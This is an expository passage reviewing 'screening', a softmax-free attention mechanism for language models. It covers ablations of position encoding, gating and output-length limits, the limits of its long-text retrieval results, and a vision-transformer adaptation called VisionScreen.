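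The September version repeats four of these tests, all except the fixed acceptance width, at 286 million parameters, with one run for each altered model. Retrieval averaged 90.7 per cent over the 30 combinations of length and depth without a position encoding, and 98.8 per cent with MiPE. Neither model did much worse on longer texts. With RoPE, retrieval mostly failed beyond the training length, although perplexity changed only modestly. So much of MiPE's advantage over RoPE comes from leaving the broad heads unrotated, and a smaller part from the position information it adds to the other heads.

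Screening without a window kept its perplexity under control with RoPE, so Nakanishi does not conclude that RoPE always prevents models from handling longer texts. RoPE seems to work badly with learned windows in particular.

The gate mainly improves ordinary prediction. Removing it at 286 million parameters raised the validation loss from 2.487 to 2.536, even though the model without a gate had slightly more parameters. Retrieval stayed nearly perfect. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that an output gate made little difference to long-text scores before they changed the position encoding.

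### What the limit on output length reveals

The 286-million-parameter model needs the limit on output length. Without it, the model still performed acceptably somewhat beyond 4,096 tokens, but perplexity rose sharply at longer lengths, and retrieval collapsed regardless of where the answer was in the text. The limit would matter little if screening heads gave every irrelevant token a relevance of zero, because adding irrelevant text would then not change their outputs.

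The collapse depended on the broad heads. When Nakanishi kept their windows at the finite lengths learned in training instead of setting them to infinity, perplexity rose later and the model kept finding answers near the end of the text. The most likely explanation is that broad heads accept more keys as a text grows, until the sum of the values becomes much longer than any in training. Some of these keys may be relevant to what the head does, but either way, the threshold alone doesn't keep the sum steady.

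With the limit in place, the choice of windows has the opposite effect. The model finds almost every answer if the broad windows are made infinite after training, but it gradually loses distant answers in long texts if they keep their learned lengths. So this adjustment contributes to the near-perfect retrieval, at least at this size.

ABCDigits is also an easy case for a fixed threshold. Longer prompts repeat the same 25 wrong lines, so a head that has learned to reject those lines in a short text can reject them in a long one. The repetition still dilutes softmax attention, because every copy takes some weight. A growing collection of documents is harder because it adds different text, some of which resembles the answer. In Gollapudi and colleagues' test on MS MARCO, even a dense retriever, which scores each document independently, found only a fifth of the answers among 10,000 documents.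 Perfect accuracy on ABCDigits therefore shows that screening resists dilution by repeated text, but not that it can distinguish an answer from thousands of near matches.

The evidence is also limited in scale. Each of the 12 models in the central comparison was trained only once. The gap between perfect retrieval and near-total failure is too large to be chance, but another run could easily change the ranking of the weaker mechanisms. Even the largest comparison with a transformer used models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. An earlier version of the paper also lists document question answering and multi-step reasoning among the tasks it did not test.

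### Independent relevance in a network

A key's relevance is independent of the other keys only if the query and the key stay the same. In every layer after the first, the head computes both from residual streams that contain information from the rest of the text. Adding a paragraph can therefore change a relevance value in a later layer, even though the keys in that layer don't compete.

BlockSearch shows how large such indirect effects can be, at least with softmax. The relevant document's highest score fell by nearly half as the collection grew, probably because earlier layers had altered the query. Screening should reduce this effect, since irrelevant tokens below the threshold also add nothing in earlier layers. But text that passes the threshold in one layer still changes the queries in the next, so screening cannot remove the effect completely.

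Nakanishi argues that relevance values should be easier to interpret than softmax weights, since zero always means rejection and they all lie on the same scale. One clear advantage of screening is that a token with high relevance always adds a long vector to the sum, because all value vectors have the same length. In a softmax head, a token with most of the weight may contribute almost nothing because its value vector is short, as with an attention sink.

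Before that sum reaches the residual stream, the limit on output length may shrink a token's contribution, and the gate may remove it. Each head also learns its own acceptance width, so a similarity of 0.7 gives a relevance of 0.16 in a head with $r = 0.5$ and zero in a head with $r = 0.2$. The paper includes maps of relevance values in a small model, but Nakanishi did not test whether they help explain or predict what a model does. One could test this by removing either the tokens a head accepts or those it rejects, and comparing how much the predictions change.

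### Screening for images

Shimomura and Hotta (2026) applied screening to images in *Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition*. They replaced softmax attention with screening in a small vision transformer and called the result VisionScreen. Background patches are the visual counterpart of irrelevant text, and softmax always gives each of them some weight.

In VisionScreen, each patch can attend to patches on all sides, so the window is a circle around the patch instead of a stretch of earlier tokens. It also uses a two-dimensional form of RoPE. Shimomura and Hotta trained VisionScreen and an ordinary vision transformer from scratch on each of two standard labelled photo datasets. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

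| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5.7 million | 68.1 | 50.3 |
| VisionScreen | 5.4 million | 72.5 | 52.4 |
| VisionScreen without the gate | – | 71.8 | – |

VisionScreen did better on both collections with slightly fewer parameters, but the gate accounts for only 0.7 points of the 4.4-point gain on ImageNet. The rest could come from the threshold, the spatial window, the new position encoding or a combination, because the baseline had none of these and Shimomura and Hotta did not test them separately. A window that favours nearby patches could be a considerable advantage by itself in a small model. Training also used only random cropping and flipping to vary the images, much less than is common for vision transformers, so the softmax model may have been further below its potential than VisionScreen.

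As in language models, the learned windows varied widely. Only a few heads covered the whole image almost evenly, and even the deeper layers had many local heads. Shimomura and Hotta also mapped which patches the models used for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The vision transformer put considerable weight on fishing equipment, while VisionScreen concentrated on the fish. This is how screening should behave, but the maps come from a single picture. Every image has the same number of patches, so the study tests whether screening helps with a fixed amount of irrelevant material, not what happens as more is added.

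*MultiScreen*, a Python package on PyPI, is a third-party implementation of the language model's architecture. Its description summarizes the method as attention without softmax, with a squared ReLU, a similarity threshold and "aggressive normalization of the values". The package includes a training script for a small text-prediction task but no results. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the original project seems to have published a replication or detailed criticism of the language results.
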